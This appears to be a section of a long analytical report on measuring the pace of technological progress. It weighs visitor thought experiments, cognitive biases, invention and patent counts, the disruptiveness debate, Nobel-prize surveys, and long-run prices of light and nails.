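Visitor tests are weakest where a thing has improved without changing its appearance. A car from 2015 is as recognisable as one from 1950, but it has seat belts, airbags and a body designed to crumple in a crash. A visitor would not notice any of this unless there was an accident. Murphy lists vaccines that have appeared since 1970, including those against hepatitis A and B, chickenpox and rotavirus. None of them would surprise his visitor from 1950, who could not tell by looking at children that they had been vaccinated.

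A visitor from 1960 looking around a modern kitchen would not see some large gains, such as the fall in infant mortality. A commenter on Phil's post quoted figures from the US Centers for Disease Control showing that about 10% of American babies died in their first year in 1915, about 3% in 1960, and around 0.5% by 2014. The rate fell much faster before 1960 in absolute terms, by 7 percentage points in 45 years against 2.5 points in the next 54, but slightly faster after 1960 in relative terms, by about 3.3% a year against 2.7%.

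Kitchens have changed in less obvious ways too. DarwinCatholic (2011) replied to Krugman and Cowen that most American households once cooked with thin pans that warped and heated unevenly, and that both the pans and the food are now much better. Nonstick coatings were a major innovation, though they make it harder to sear meat. He mainly concluded that he cooks more than either economist. This points to a problem with the method as a whole, since people who know an activity well see improvements that others miss.

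Falling prices are just as hard to see. When Thiel complained about aircraft speeds, the writer Virginia Postrel replied that fares had fallen so far that people often flew 500-mile trips they would once have driven (Econlib, 2012). Fares fell partly because the United States broke up a government-enforced airline cartel, so a comparison of technological eras should not count the whole drop as technical progress.

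Small improvements also multiply. HumanProgress uses Smil's estimates of annual gains of 2% in batteries and 1.5% in the efficiency of energy production, and an annual fall of about 2% in the energy needed to make steel. A device that benefited fully from all three would improve by about 5.6% a year and be twice as good in 13 years. Real devices have other costs, so this is only an illustration, but such gains can make the service a product provides much better or cheaper over decades, even if the product looks the same.

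### Taking away the screens

Eric Weinstein, a mathematician who has worked with Thiel, suggests taking away fashion and computer screens, then asking "how do you know you're not in 1973?" He made the same argument in a conversation with Thiel, which The Portal Wiki dates to 2019, by proposing to go into a room and remove every screen.

HumanProgress calls it cheating to exclude screens from such comparisons. Computers now help engineers design buildings, keep aircraft safe and manage supply chains, so their effects would remain in a room even without the screens. Any other period would also look stagnant without its leading technology. An American living room of 1940 without anything electrical would lose its lamps, radio and telephone, and would look much more like one from 1870.

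Weinstein's remark is still reasonable evidence that visible change since 1973 has come from fewer kinds of technology. Gordon sorts the great inventions of the late nineteenth century into five groups: electricity; the internal combustion engine; running water, plumbing and central heating; chemicals, plastics and medicines; and devices for communication and entertainment. Without electricity, the America of 1940 would still have had cars, sewers and new drugs, though many of them would have worked less well, whereas without computing, a visitor to 2019 would have found much less that was new. The remark is poor evidence that the total change has been small, because one technology that alters nearly every job could matter more than several that each alter one. Looking around a room also wouldn't reveal improvements such as safer flights or lower infant mortality.

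### Why memory pulls both ways

*Salience*, or how readily people notice or recall something, distorts these comparisons in both directions. Recent inventions come to mind easily because people remember life without them and still hear about them in the news, so current progress looks faster than it is. But people soon stop noticing improvements they use every day, which makes progress look slower.

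The form of the question often decides which effect is stronger, though neither form is wrong. When people are asked what is new, they think of recent inventions such as phones and AI. Gordon instead asks what they would hate to lose, and the first answer is then an old necessity they rarely mention, running water.

Novelty can wear off quickly. In *Technology and Social Change*, Krugman (2026) wrote in June 2026 that he found it hard to believe ChatGPT was less than four years old, since AI was already everywhere. Disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 may partly reflect the same quick adjustment, as users compared it with the models they already had.

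### What the experiments tested

Psychologists have studied several of the mental habits behind these judgments, though seldom in relation to technology. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) showed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants chose first place for most of them, since words are much easier to think of by their first letter.

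In another of their experiments, people heard a recording of 39 names, 19 belonging to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. When 99 other listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names.

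The same habit affects judgments about the real world. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. Similarly, the Moon landing and the smartphone may inflate people's estimates of how inventive their decades were, while better pipes and pallets count for nothing. This is plausible, but it extends the experiments by analogy.

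Hindsight may distort the visitor's reactions in a different way. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group saw only the account, while four others also read that one of the outcomes had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. In all 24 comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had seen only the account, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, the estimated chance of a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. In a second experiment, students who tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome still overestimated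 what they would have foreseen.

Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021, and the other two failed. One of the failures was a preregistered 2025 study, which concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Hindsight bias may be real but less reliable than its fame suggests.

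If hindsight bias carries over to technology, it would make later inventions look like obvious extensions of earlier ones. Now that everyone has seen a mobile phone, it seems natural that a person from 1950 would take it for a cordless telephone. Murphy's visitor is calm partly because Murphy knows how the technology developed. The bias should affect older inventions too, since the car now looks like an obvious successor to the carriage. It therefore does not clearly favour either half of the century.

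People also underestimate growth that builds on itself. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median answer was 512 among students who saw the sequence in ascending order (1 × 2 × 3...) and 2,250 among those who saw it in descending order (8 × 7 × 6...). The correct answer is 40,320. The students had extrapolated from the first few steps, which gave little idea of how large the later ones would be.

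In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to extend the series by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities. This task is closer to a forecaster's than those in the other experiments, because some technical quantities grow exponentially for decades. A person who judges such a trend by eye will probably expect too little growth. But the bias is not evidence of whether a given trend will continue, and adding extra growth to every curve as a correction would mislead a forecaster.

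Research on collective memory has come closest to studying technology itself. Cristian Candia and colleagues (2019) measured how attention to scientific papers, patents, songs, films and biographies fades. In each case, attention fell steeply at first and then much more slowly. They attributed this pattern to the difference between what people still talk about and what survives only in records. For patents, however, they measured citations, which reflect the attention of inventors and examiners rather than the public. None of these studies had people compare one technological era with another, so they give good reasons to distrust impressions of the pace of progress but don't show how much to correct them.

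### Counting what people use

The historian David Edgerton thinks the trouble starts with dating technologies by when they were invented. In *The Shock of the Old*, he argues for a history of technologies in use. *Rocket science no match for a washing appliance*, a 2007 review in Times Higher Education, summarises his view that historians and popular writers have paid too much attention to innovation and to spectacular objects such as rockets, and too little to everyday ones such as washing machines. The review opens with Richard Nixon, then vice-president, asking the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev in 1959 whether it would not be better to compete in washing machines than in rockets.

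Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of household technology, had earlier made a related complaint in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*. She observed that people tend to think of technology in "grandiose terms", as things like railways and huge computers, and so overlook what happened inside the house.

The history of kitchens supports them both. Dishwashers date from the 1930s, by Field's account, but became common only from the 1960s. History Matters' *Model kitchens* contrasts the wood stove in a model kitchen of 1899 with the electric one in a showcase of 1924, but notes that many families could not afford such novelties and that over a third of American households still had wood or coal stoves. A timeline of inventions would place the electric stove in the 1920s, though much of the country did not yet have one. In Kelly's farmhouses, mobile phones arrived before toilets, the reverse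 of the order in which they were invented.

Comparing everyday life shifts credit for progress to later decades, as in Greer's account of the 1950s. It also draws attention to poorer countries, where the spread of old technologies may be the largest change in people's lives. The result depends on whose lives are compared. Gordon reports that 93% of Iowa farmers owned a car by 1926, so cars were common among them well before the middle of the century.

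Ownership figures show when a technology became part of ordinary life, but not how much people benefited from it. According to American Heritage, slightly more than half the households in Zanesville, Ohio, owned a vacuum cleaner in 1926, and 70% of American homes had one by 1960. Yet the magazine argues that the machine did not save housewives any labour.

### Making the comparison fairer

A writer can remove much of the bias by deciding what to compare before looking at the periods. The list should name needs, such as washing, keeping warm, travelling, treating illness, sending messages and passing an evening, because a list of devices will favour the period that produced them. The writer then records how people met each need in 1900, 1950 and 2000, how long it took, what it cost and how dangerous it was. This method counts improvements such as safer cars and cheaper flights. Fixing the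 list in advance also prevents the writer from leaving out office work after seeing that it doesn't fit the argument.

The writer still decides how finely to divide the list, however, and three entries for cooking would give it three times the weight of a single entry. Drawing activities at random from time-use diaries avoids this. Something that takes three hours a day would come up thirty times as often as something that takes six minutes. The diaries should come from both eras, since a diary from 1900 includes carrying water and one from 2000 includes email, and using only one would favour the changes that affected that era's activities. Rare, high-stakes events such as childbirth and surgery would hardly ever appear in the sample, so they need a separate count.

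Time spent is also a poor guide to value, as a few minutes with an antibiotic may matter more than a year of television. To measure value, researchers can ask people what they would pay to keep each technology, or how much money they would want before giving it up for a year. Gordon's choice is a rough version of this with two unequal bundles. Asking about one item at a time is better, though the answers can't be added up to a total, because a refrigerator is worth nothing to a household that has just given up electricity. People may also struggle to picture the alternative. Gordon suspects that a roomful of 15-year-olds could not imagine a world without Facebook or one without running water. Researchers should therefore tell people about the 148 miles and the 35 tons before asking them to put a price on running water.

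## Counting inventions and discoveries

Counting inventions is meant to measure progress without relying on how astonished anyone feels. A researcher takes a list of important events in the history of technology, counts how many fall in each decade, perhaps divides by the population, and treats the result as the rate of progress. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the list is harder to trust. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, note that compiling an accurate and complete list takes a lot of labour and expert knowledge. They add that such lists tend to overrate single inventions, when much progress comes from a long series of them.

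### Kurzweil and Huebner

The best-known count supporting acceleration appears in a chart in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which combines milestones from many published lists. The chart plots how long ago each milestone happened against the wait until the next one, with both times on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, and the waits shrink steadily towards the present. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen reports that Kurzweil's compilation of trends points to a "singularity" in 2045, when innovation would become so fast that extrapolation breaks down. The other estimates Heylighen lists range from 2005 to 2062. He believes innovation is accelerating but puts little weight on the date.

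Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, reached the opposite conclusion in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a single reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, divided the number in each year by the world's population, and fitted a modified bell curve to the results. The curve peaks in 1873. Huebner expected it to fall below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages, in 2024. From the area under the curve, adjusted for population, he estimated that the world had reached 85% of the "economic limit" of technology by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

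The decline comes from dividing by population. The world had 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 6.1 billion in 2000, so the number of events would have had to grow 3.8-fold just to keep the rate level. With standard population estimates, Huebner's published formula gives an average of about 15 events a year per billion people from 1900 to 1950, and about 10 from 1950 to 2000. Multiplying by population gives about 29 events a year in the first half of the century and about 39 in the second, so the total rose even though the rate per person fell.

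Huebner wanted to know how inventive the average person is, so it made sense to divide the number of inventions by population. This makes less sense for judging how fast technology changes around people, because they can all use the same invention. A billion more people could use the method for making penicillin without leaving less of it for anyone else.

Huebner recognised that much of the world's population growth took place in poor countries that contributed few inventions, so he also counted patents granted to Americans per head of the American population. That rate peaked in 1916. But Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that, after halving by 1985, it had recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999, which would be unexpected if invention were approaching a limit. The 85% figure is even weaker, because the area under a bell curve is finite and fitting one to any record will therefore produce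 a limit, whether or not technology has one.

Ted Modis, a Swiss physicist and futurist, took a position between the two. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) quotes a summary of his view, according to which he agrees with Huebner that exponential change can't last but expects a long, slow decline that mirrors the climb. If he is right, people living near the peak would have seen change speed up for as long as anyone could remember and would naturally expect that to continue. A review quoted in MetaFilter's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) suggests that people may lose interest in developing technology further as it meets more of their needs, which could explain a falling count.

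### The perspective effect

Counts like these also depend on who wrote things down, and when. Years before Kurzweil's chart appeared, the computer scientist Peter Turney warned in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (1999) that records of the recent past are better than records of the distant past, which may create the illusion that innovation has become more frequent. He also mentioned population growth and the difficulty of setting an objective threshold for importance. He too thinks, however, that cultural evolution is accelerating.

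Suppose exactly one important invention appears every year. Someone compiling a list of important inventions includes all those from the last ten years, but the chance that an older one makes the list is 10 divided by its age in years. An invention from 20 years ago has a 50% chance, and one from 200 years ago has a 5% chance.

| Years before the list was compiled | Inventions made | Expected number listed | Average gap between listed inventions |
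|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 6.9 | 1.4 years |
| 20 to 40 | 20 | 6.9 | 2.9 years |
| 40 to 80 | 40 | 6.9 | 5.8 years |
| 80 to 160 | 80 | 6.9 | 11.5 years |
| 160 to 320 | 160 | 6.9 | 23.1 years |

Each row covers twice as many years as the row above but has the same expected number of entries, 10 × ln(2). The average gap doubles whenever the age doubles, so these inventions would also fall along a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even though the true rate never changed.

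A compiler working in 2000 under this rule would list about 26 inventions from 1950 to 2000 and about 7 from 1900 to 1950, and might conclude that the rate of progress had nearly quadrupled. A compiler working in 2050 would list about 7 from the later period and 4 from the earlier one, so most of the apparent acceleration would disappear even though nothing about either period had changed.

The example shows that Kurzweil's chart would look much the same under steady progress and fading records as under real acceleration. Combining many lists doesn't solve this problem if all the compilers looked back from roughly the same date. The example doesn't show that Kurzweil is wrong, and real compilers may forget at a different rate.

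Huebner's source has the same flaw. Bunch and Hellemans give 37 separate entries to space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and a historian would be unlikely to give as many to the voyages of one early steamship. Huebner argued that such entries made his estimate of the decline conservative. He was right, because finer recent detail raises the count for recent years, which favours Kurzweil's conclusion over his.

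Turney's solution was to measure how quickly new technologies replace old ones instead of counting innovations. But he admitted that technologies don't form species, so it is hard to say when one has gone extinct.

### Patents unlike earlier ones but like later ones

Patents offer a much larger record, and no historian had to select them. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) compared the texts of over nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. It looked for patents that differed from earlier ones but resembled later ones, on the theory that these had changed the direction of invention.

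The researchers measured how much vocabulary each pair of patents shared, giving most weight to words that were still rare when the earlier patent appeared. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so later patents that used it count as strongly similar to his, however common the phrase had become by then. The researchers then added up each patent's similarity to patents from the following ten years and divided the total by its total similarity to patents from the previous five. A patent with a total of 40 for later patents and 10 for earlier ones would score 4, while one in a crowded field with 40 for both would score 1.

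Next they subtracted the average score for each year, to remove the effects of changing language and uneven scanning. They counted the top-scoring 10% of all patents as breakthroughs and divided each year's count by the American population. The index shows three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. The second wave includes plastics and chemicals, and the third includes computing, genetics and telecommunications. The twentieth century therefore had about fifteen years of high activity in each half.

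To test the scores, Kelly and colleagues listed about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked at the 74th percentile by score, compared with the 54th by citations. The scores still placed Morse code and pasteurization in the bottom fifth. Citations did badly mainly because the patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947. The first recorded citation of Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent is from 1956. When the researchers built their index from the citations each patent received in its first ten years, it showed essentially no innovation before the 1940s, an example of the perspective effect.

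The text-based index is also sensitive to the number of patents. If scores were spread around the yearly average in the same way every year, a tenth of each year's patents would count as breakthroughs, and the index would follow patents per head. Kelly and colleagues show that patents per head rose sharply after 1980, so some of the latest wave may reflect a greater tendency to patent. They also acknowledge that the rise of software patents could make those patents look more influential than they are. Subtracting the yearly average also removes any real change in importance that affected all patents alike.

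### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk used citations to measure whether new work replaces older work or builds on it. They studied 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. Their CD index covers the five years after a paper comes out. Each later paper scores +1 if it cites the original but none of the original's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. If six later papers cite only the original, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it made earlier models obsolete.

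Average scores in the social sciences fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and in the physical sciences from 0.36 to 0. For patents in computers and communications, they fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. Yet the yearly number of highly disruptive papers and patents, which is the more relevant measure of how often science changes direction, stayed nearly constant while the total number of publications grew enormously. As with Huebner's events, the decline appears after dividing by something that was growing.

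The decline in the average is disputed. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 once another paper cites it, because the database lists no earlier work that the citing paper could also cite. In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, which The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1, most of them without recorded references, and checked a random hundred of each. In these samples, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents had references that the database had missed. Such errors are more common in older records, so they make the past look more disruptive. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline.

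In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply that the critics used a worse database than the original study. They say that a fifth of the matched entries in the critics' database are not research, and they found 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back* among the works without references. Of the hundred papers the critics checked, 48 also appear in the original database, which properly records the references for 45 of them. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical model to the original data, the disruptiveness score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this drop to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

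That answers the claim that the whole decline is an error, but the remaining decline is much smaller. A fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original drop in either the physical or the social sciences. Faulty records may not explain all of the difference, since the model also adjusts for changes in how researchers cite. The Economist describes a separate argument by Alexander Petersen and colleagues that scores should fall anyway as the literature grows. Papers have more earlier work to cite, and as their reference lists lengthen, they are more likely to cite a paper's predecessors along with the paper itself. After allowing for this, Petersen's team found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

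*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies. Most of them, including some that use no citations, report a decline like the one Park and his co-authors found. One analysed the wording of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Kelly and colleagues found a wave of breakthroughs in similar records over the same years, but they counted exceptional patents, so the typical patent could still have become less original.

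The number 105 overstates the independent support. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the inventory's authors, their reply to Holst is one of its entries, and many of the studies use the same few databases. A study of mobile phones found that each company's first product line was its most disruptive, as one would expect of products with few predecessors in the data. Patents near the start of the records pose a similar problem. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) criticises the way Park and colleagues' data cut off and exclude citations, and finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

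Even with a perfect record of citations, disruption might not be a good measure of progress. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on how some viruses copy their genetic material into DNA won a Nobel Prize, yet its disruption score is −0.55 because later researchers kept citing the work it built on. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a study in which Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors argue that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields whose researchers ignore one another's work. If so, a decline in those scores could be an improvement.

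### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. Nanopolitan (2018) quotes their description of the method, in which 93 physicists judged 1,370 pairs. A pair might be the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. For each decade, Collison and Nielsen then estimated how likely a discovery made in that decade was to be judged more important than one from another decade.

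Physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution, and saw a broad decline afterwards. According to Clancy's *Science is getting harder*, chemists and medical researchers instead preferred discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century to those from the first, with no clear trend within the second half. The survey gives little support to the idea of a general slowdown in science, though those who ran it stress that research spending and the number of researchers had grown enormously in the meantime.

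Nobel Prizes are a poor way to count discoveries. The committees give out about the same number of prizes each year, however many discoveries deserve one. If the number of great discoveries doubled, the survey would still compare only the few that won, and the rest would have to wait for a prize. Physicists may also favour the 1920s because later physics built on that decade's work and because they learned about it as students.

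Collison and Nielsen stopped their graph at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by the time they wrote. They call this shortage "itself suggestive" in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes. Clancy reports that before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to work published in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. Either weaker recent work or a growing queue of strong older work would produce this pattern, and the prize dates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

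Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood's *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (2019) reviewed the debates on economic and scientific progress alongside other measures. Ricochet's *If the Rate of Scientific Progress Is Slowing, America Must Step Up* quotes their conclusion that there is "good and also wide-ranging evidence" of a slowdown. Agreement among many imperfect measures is some evidence, but it is weaker when the measures share a flaw. Huebner divides by people, Park and colleagues average over papers, and Bloom and colleagues divide by researchers. All three denominators grew rapidly in the twentieth century, so falling ratios are weaker evidence of a slowdown than falling totals would be.

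### Why the last twenty years are hardest to count

All of these methods can be used to judge an invention only after time has passed. Kelly and colleagues compare each patent with those of the next ten years, so a patent from 2026 could not receive its full score until 2036. Park and colleagues need five years of later citations and ended their data in 2010. Huebner's last plotted point covers the 1990s, and Nobel committees often wait decades to award a prize.

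Even a completed window can be too short. A compiler in 1900 could have listed the internal combustion engine, but there were too few cars on the roads to give much sign of its eventual effects. Kelly and colleagues concede that their measure may undervalue innovations whose effects take longer to appear. A fixed window therefore favours fields such as software, where imitators can respond within months, over fields where new products need factories or clinical trials.

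Counts of recent technology can be too high or too low. Compilers include many recent events that later historians will drop, which inflates the count, but they also miss some of the most important ones because they can't yet recognise them. Nobody knows which error is larger, and it probably varies between lists. An encyclopedia that records every space mission tends to overcount recent events, while a prize committee that waits thirty years tends to undercount them.

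Recent results can be unsettled, as they are for AI. The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes one study in which AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and another in which AI patents became less disruptive over roughly the two decades to 2020. Papers and patents may have followed different trends, or five years of citations may be too few to tell.

A fairer comparison would judge each period from the same distance in time. A researcher would compare today's view of 2006–2026 with the view people in 1970 had of 1950–1970, rather than with today's view of that earlier period. Successive editions of the same reference work could supply the lists of inventions and discoveries, provided that the editors had applied the same standard for inclusion throughout.

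## Following one technology: performance, price and spread

The light bulb is one entry in a list of inventions, regardless of how bright it was, what it cost or how many homes had one. Researchers can measure all three by following a single technology over time. They usually start with the cost of a fixed service, which economists call its *quality-adjusted price*.

### The price of light

In the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, economics writer Tim Harford explains that ordinary prices can mislead when a service improves. A journey from Lisbon to Luanda once took days by steamship and now takes hours by plane. If travellers willingly pay twice as much to fly, it makes little sense to record that the journey has doubled in price, because they are buying a better service.

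The Yale economist William Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, avoided the problem by choosing a service that hardly changes. A lumen is the same whether it comes from a candle, which gives off about 13, or a bulb. He worked out how much light each device produces per unit of energy, and he tested the oldest devices himself. He burned 20 pounds of firewood over three hours and measured the light with a meter, then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. He calculated the price of light from each device's efficiency and the price of its fuel, then divided it by the hourly wage to get the hours of work needed to buy that light.

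According to Human Progress, Nordhaus found that an open fire gives 0.00235 lumens per watt, a sesame-oil lamp 0.06 and a spermaceti candle 0.10. A filament bulb from 1883 gave 2.6, and a compact fluorescent bulb from 1992 gave 68, about 29,000 times as much as the fire. The price of light, measured in hours of work, fell by an even larger factor. A thousand lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in 54 minutes, took 58 hours of work to obtain in the Stone Age, 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. The price fell 25-fold between 1800 and 1900, or about 3% a year, and 1,800-fold between 1900 and 1992, or about 8% a year.

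Part of the fall in the hours of work needed to buy light comes from rising wages, which would have reduced those hours even if lamps had not improved. Relative to other consumer prices, light became about 3,400 times cheaper between 1800 and 1992, according to a figure from Nordhaus cited in *The Price of Nails since 1700* (Sichel, 2017). The hours of work needed to buy it fell by a factor of about 45,000. The remaining factor of 13 is roughly the growth in what an hour's wage could buy.

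Nordhaus's main result concerns the official record. He found that conventional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Suppose candlelight costs ten cents an hour and a new lamp gives the same light for two. If neither price changes afterwards, an index that follows candles and lamps as separate products shows no fall at all, although a household that switches pays 80% less. Repeated from 1800 to 1992, such omissions amount to an error of between 3.6% and 3.9% a year. (Light may be an extreme case, and what errors like this do to estimates of national output is a separate question.)

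Even light is not a perfectly constant service, since a fire also cooks food and keeps people warm, and tallow candles stank. The method still works well for light because buyers care mostly about brightness, which can be measured in lumens, whereas medical care has no comparable unit.

### The light people used

Nordhaus followed the best technology of each period. In *Seven centuries of energy services*, Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006) instead estimated the average price the British paid for light. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, they combined the price of fuel, the price of equipment and the efficiency of the technology, then weighted each source of light by its share of consumption.

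Their data allow a direct comparison of half-centuries. *The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) used the data to estimate British prices of light in 2005 dollars per million lumen-hours. The last two columns below follow from those prices.

| Year | Price | Fall over the previous 50 years | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | $14,846 | | |
| 1850 | $1,386 | 10.7-fold | 4.6% |
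| 1900 | $520 | 2.7-fold | 1.9% |
| 1950 | $20.90 | 25-fold | 6.2% |
| 2000 | $2.10 | 10-fold | 4.5% |

The price of light fell faster from 1900 to 1950 than from 1950 to 2000, both in relative terms and in absolute ones ($499 in the first period and $19 in the second). But Tsao and colleagues warn that historical estimates depend on assumptions about which lamps people were using. If the 1950 price was $33 instead of $20.90, the price fell by the same proportion in both halves of the century.

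Of the four half-centuries, the one that produced the electric bulb had the smallest fall in the average price of light. In 1900 the British still got most of their light from gas and kerosene. A count of inventions would place electric light in the decades before 1900, but most of its effect on the average price came in the decades after.

A series for one component can mislead in the other direction. Conversable Economist (2022) describes Haitz's law, a prediction from 2000 that the cost per lumen of LED lighting would fall tenfold every decade. Yet most of the cost of lighting a room is electricity. In an example from Tsao and colleagues, a compact fluorescent bulb cost $3 in 2008 and used $19 of electricity over its life. If the bulb's price had fallen tenfold with no change in its efficiency, its light would have cost only 12% less.

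### The price of nails

Sichel chose to study nails because a nail from 1750 would look familiar today, so nearly any fall in price must come from cheaper production. An eighteenth-century blacksmith took about a minute to make a nail, while a modern machine makes 300 to 450 a minute. In a 2017 draft, Sichel estimates that output per worker has risen about 1,400-fold, assuming one worker tends four machines.

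The price fell far less, because it also covers iron, energy and machinery, and because wages rose. In the draft, nails became about 15 times cheaper relative to other consumer goods between their price peak in the mid-1700s and the mid-1900s. The published version, *The Price of Nails since 1695* (Sichel, 2022), gives a factor of about 10, starting from the late 1700s. NBER's *Tracking the Price of Nails since 1695* (2022) puts this decline at about 1.5% a year. Starting a series at a peak makes the fall look bigger.

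Even nail prices need some adjustment for quality. Sellers priced nails by the pound, and a pound held about 85 two-inch cut nails or about 150 of the thinner wire nails that replaced them around 1890. If a pound of each had cost the same, a wire nail would have been 43% cheaper than a cut nail. But a cut nail grips wood about twice as hard, so wire nails would have been 13% more expensive for the same holding power. Many jobs need no more grip than a wire nail provides, so neither figure is right for every buyer.

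Nail prices have risen since the middle of the twentieth century. Materials became more expensive, and American manufacturers left cheap nails to importers and moved into specialised ones. Over the same period, the nail gun made driving a nail much less work, so nail prices alone understate how much joining two boards has improved for builders.

### What a price fall is worth

In 1810 nails accounted for about 0.4% of the American economy. Sichel compares this with household purchases of computers, at about 0.3% of GDP in 2019, and air travel, at about 0.5%. These shares matter because a fall in a product's price helps people only to the extent that they spend money on it.

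Suppose a household spends a share *s* of its income on light. If the price drops by 1%, the household can buy everything it bought before and still have *s* × 1% of its income left over. If the share then stays the same as the price keeps falling, the gains add up to

ln(income gain factor) = *s* × ln(old price / new price).

Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) applies this reasoning to light. By its figures, light that took 45 hours of work to buy in Babylon now takes one second, a 162,000-fold fall in price. The natural logarithm of 162,000 is about 12, and 0.72% of income is spent on light, so the gain is 0.0072 × 12, or 0.086. This makes people about 9% richer than they would be with Babylonian lighting. The post gives 90%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. It also cautions that an economy that lost its lamps could rearrange work to limit the damage,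 so the true figure may be lower.

The assumption of a constant share is the weakest part of the calculation. Scientific American's *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost* reports that people have spent about 0.7% of GDP on light for 300 years. But multiplying Tsao and colleagues' British prices by their estimates of consumption gives shares that range from 2.1% in 1900 to 0.3% in 2000. These shares look constant only on a chart where consumption varies by a factor of more than 100,000. With a share of 0.3%, the gain since Babylon would be about 4%, and with a share of 2.1% it would be about 29%. Household budgets varied even more in some cases, and Econlife reports that a typical middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on lighting in 1800 and now spends less than 1%.

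The same formula gives a rough comparison of light, computing and nails. The price declines below are relative to other consumer prices and come from Sichel.

| Service | Fall in price | Share of spending | Gain in real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 1800 to 1992 | 3,400-fold | 0.72% | 6% |
| Computing, 1850 to early 2000s | 3 trillion-fold | 0.3% | 9% |
| Nails, late 1700s to mid-1900s | 10-fold | 0.4% | 0.9% |

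The price of computing fell by a factor almost a billion times that for light, but the resulting gain was only 50% larger. The estimate of computing's gain is crude, because it leaves out business spending on computers and assumes that households were already buying them in 1850. A tenfold fall in the price of something that takes 30% of spending, as food does in many poor countries, would double real income. A dramatic fall in price is therefore weak evidence that an era transformed the lives of the people in it.

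### Rates across many technologies

Light and nails are two hand-picked cases, so judging what is normal requires a larger sample. Singh and colleagues divided nearly all American patents into 1,757 groups, each serving one function with one body of knowledge. They estimated that performance improves by less than 25% a year in more than 80% of the groups. Their estimates range from about 2% a year to more than 200%, and software dominates the fast end.

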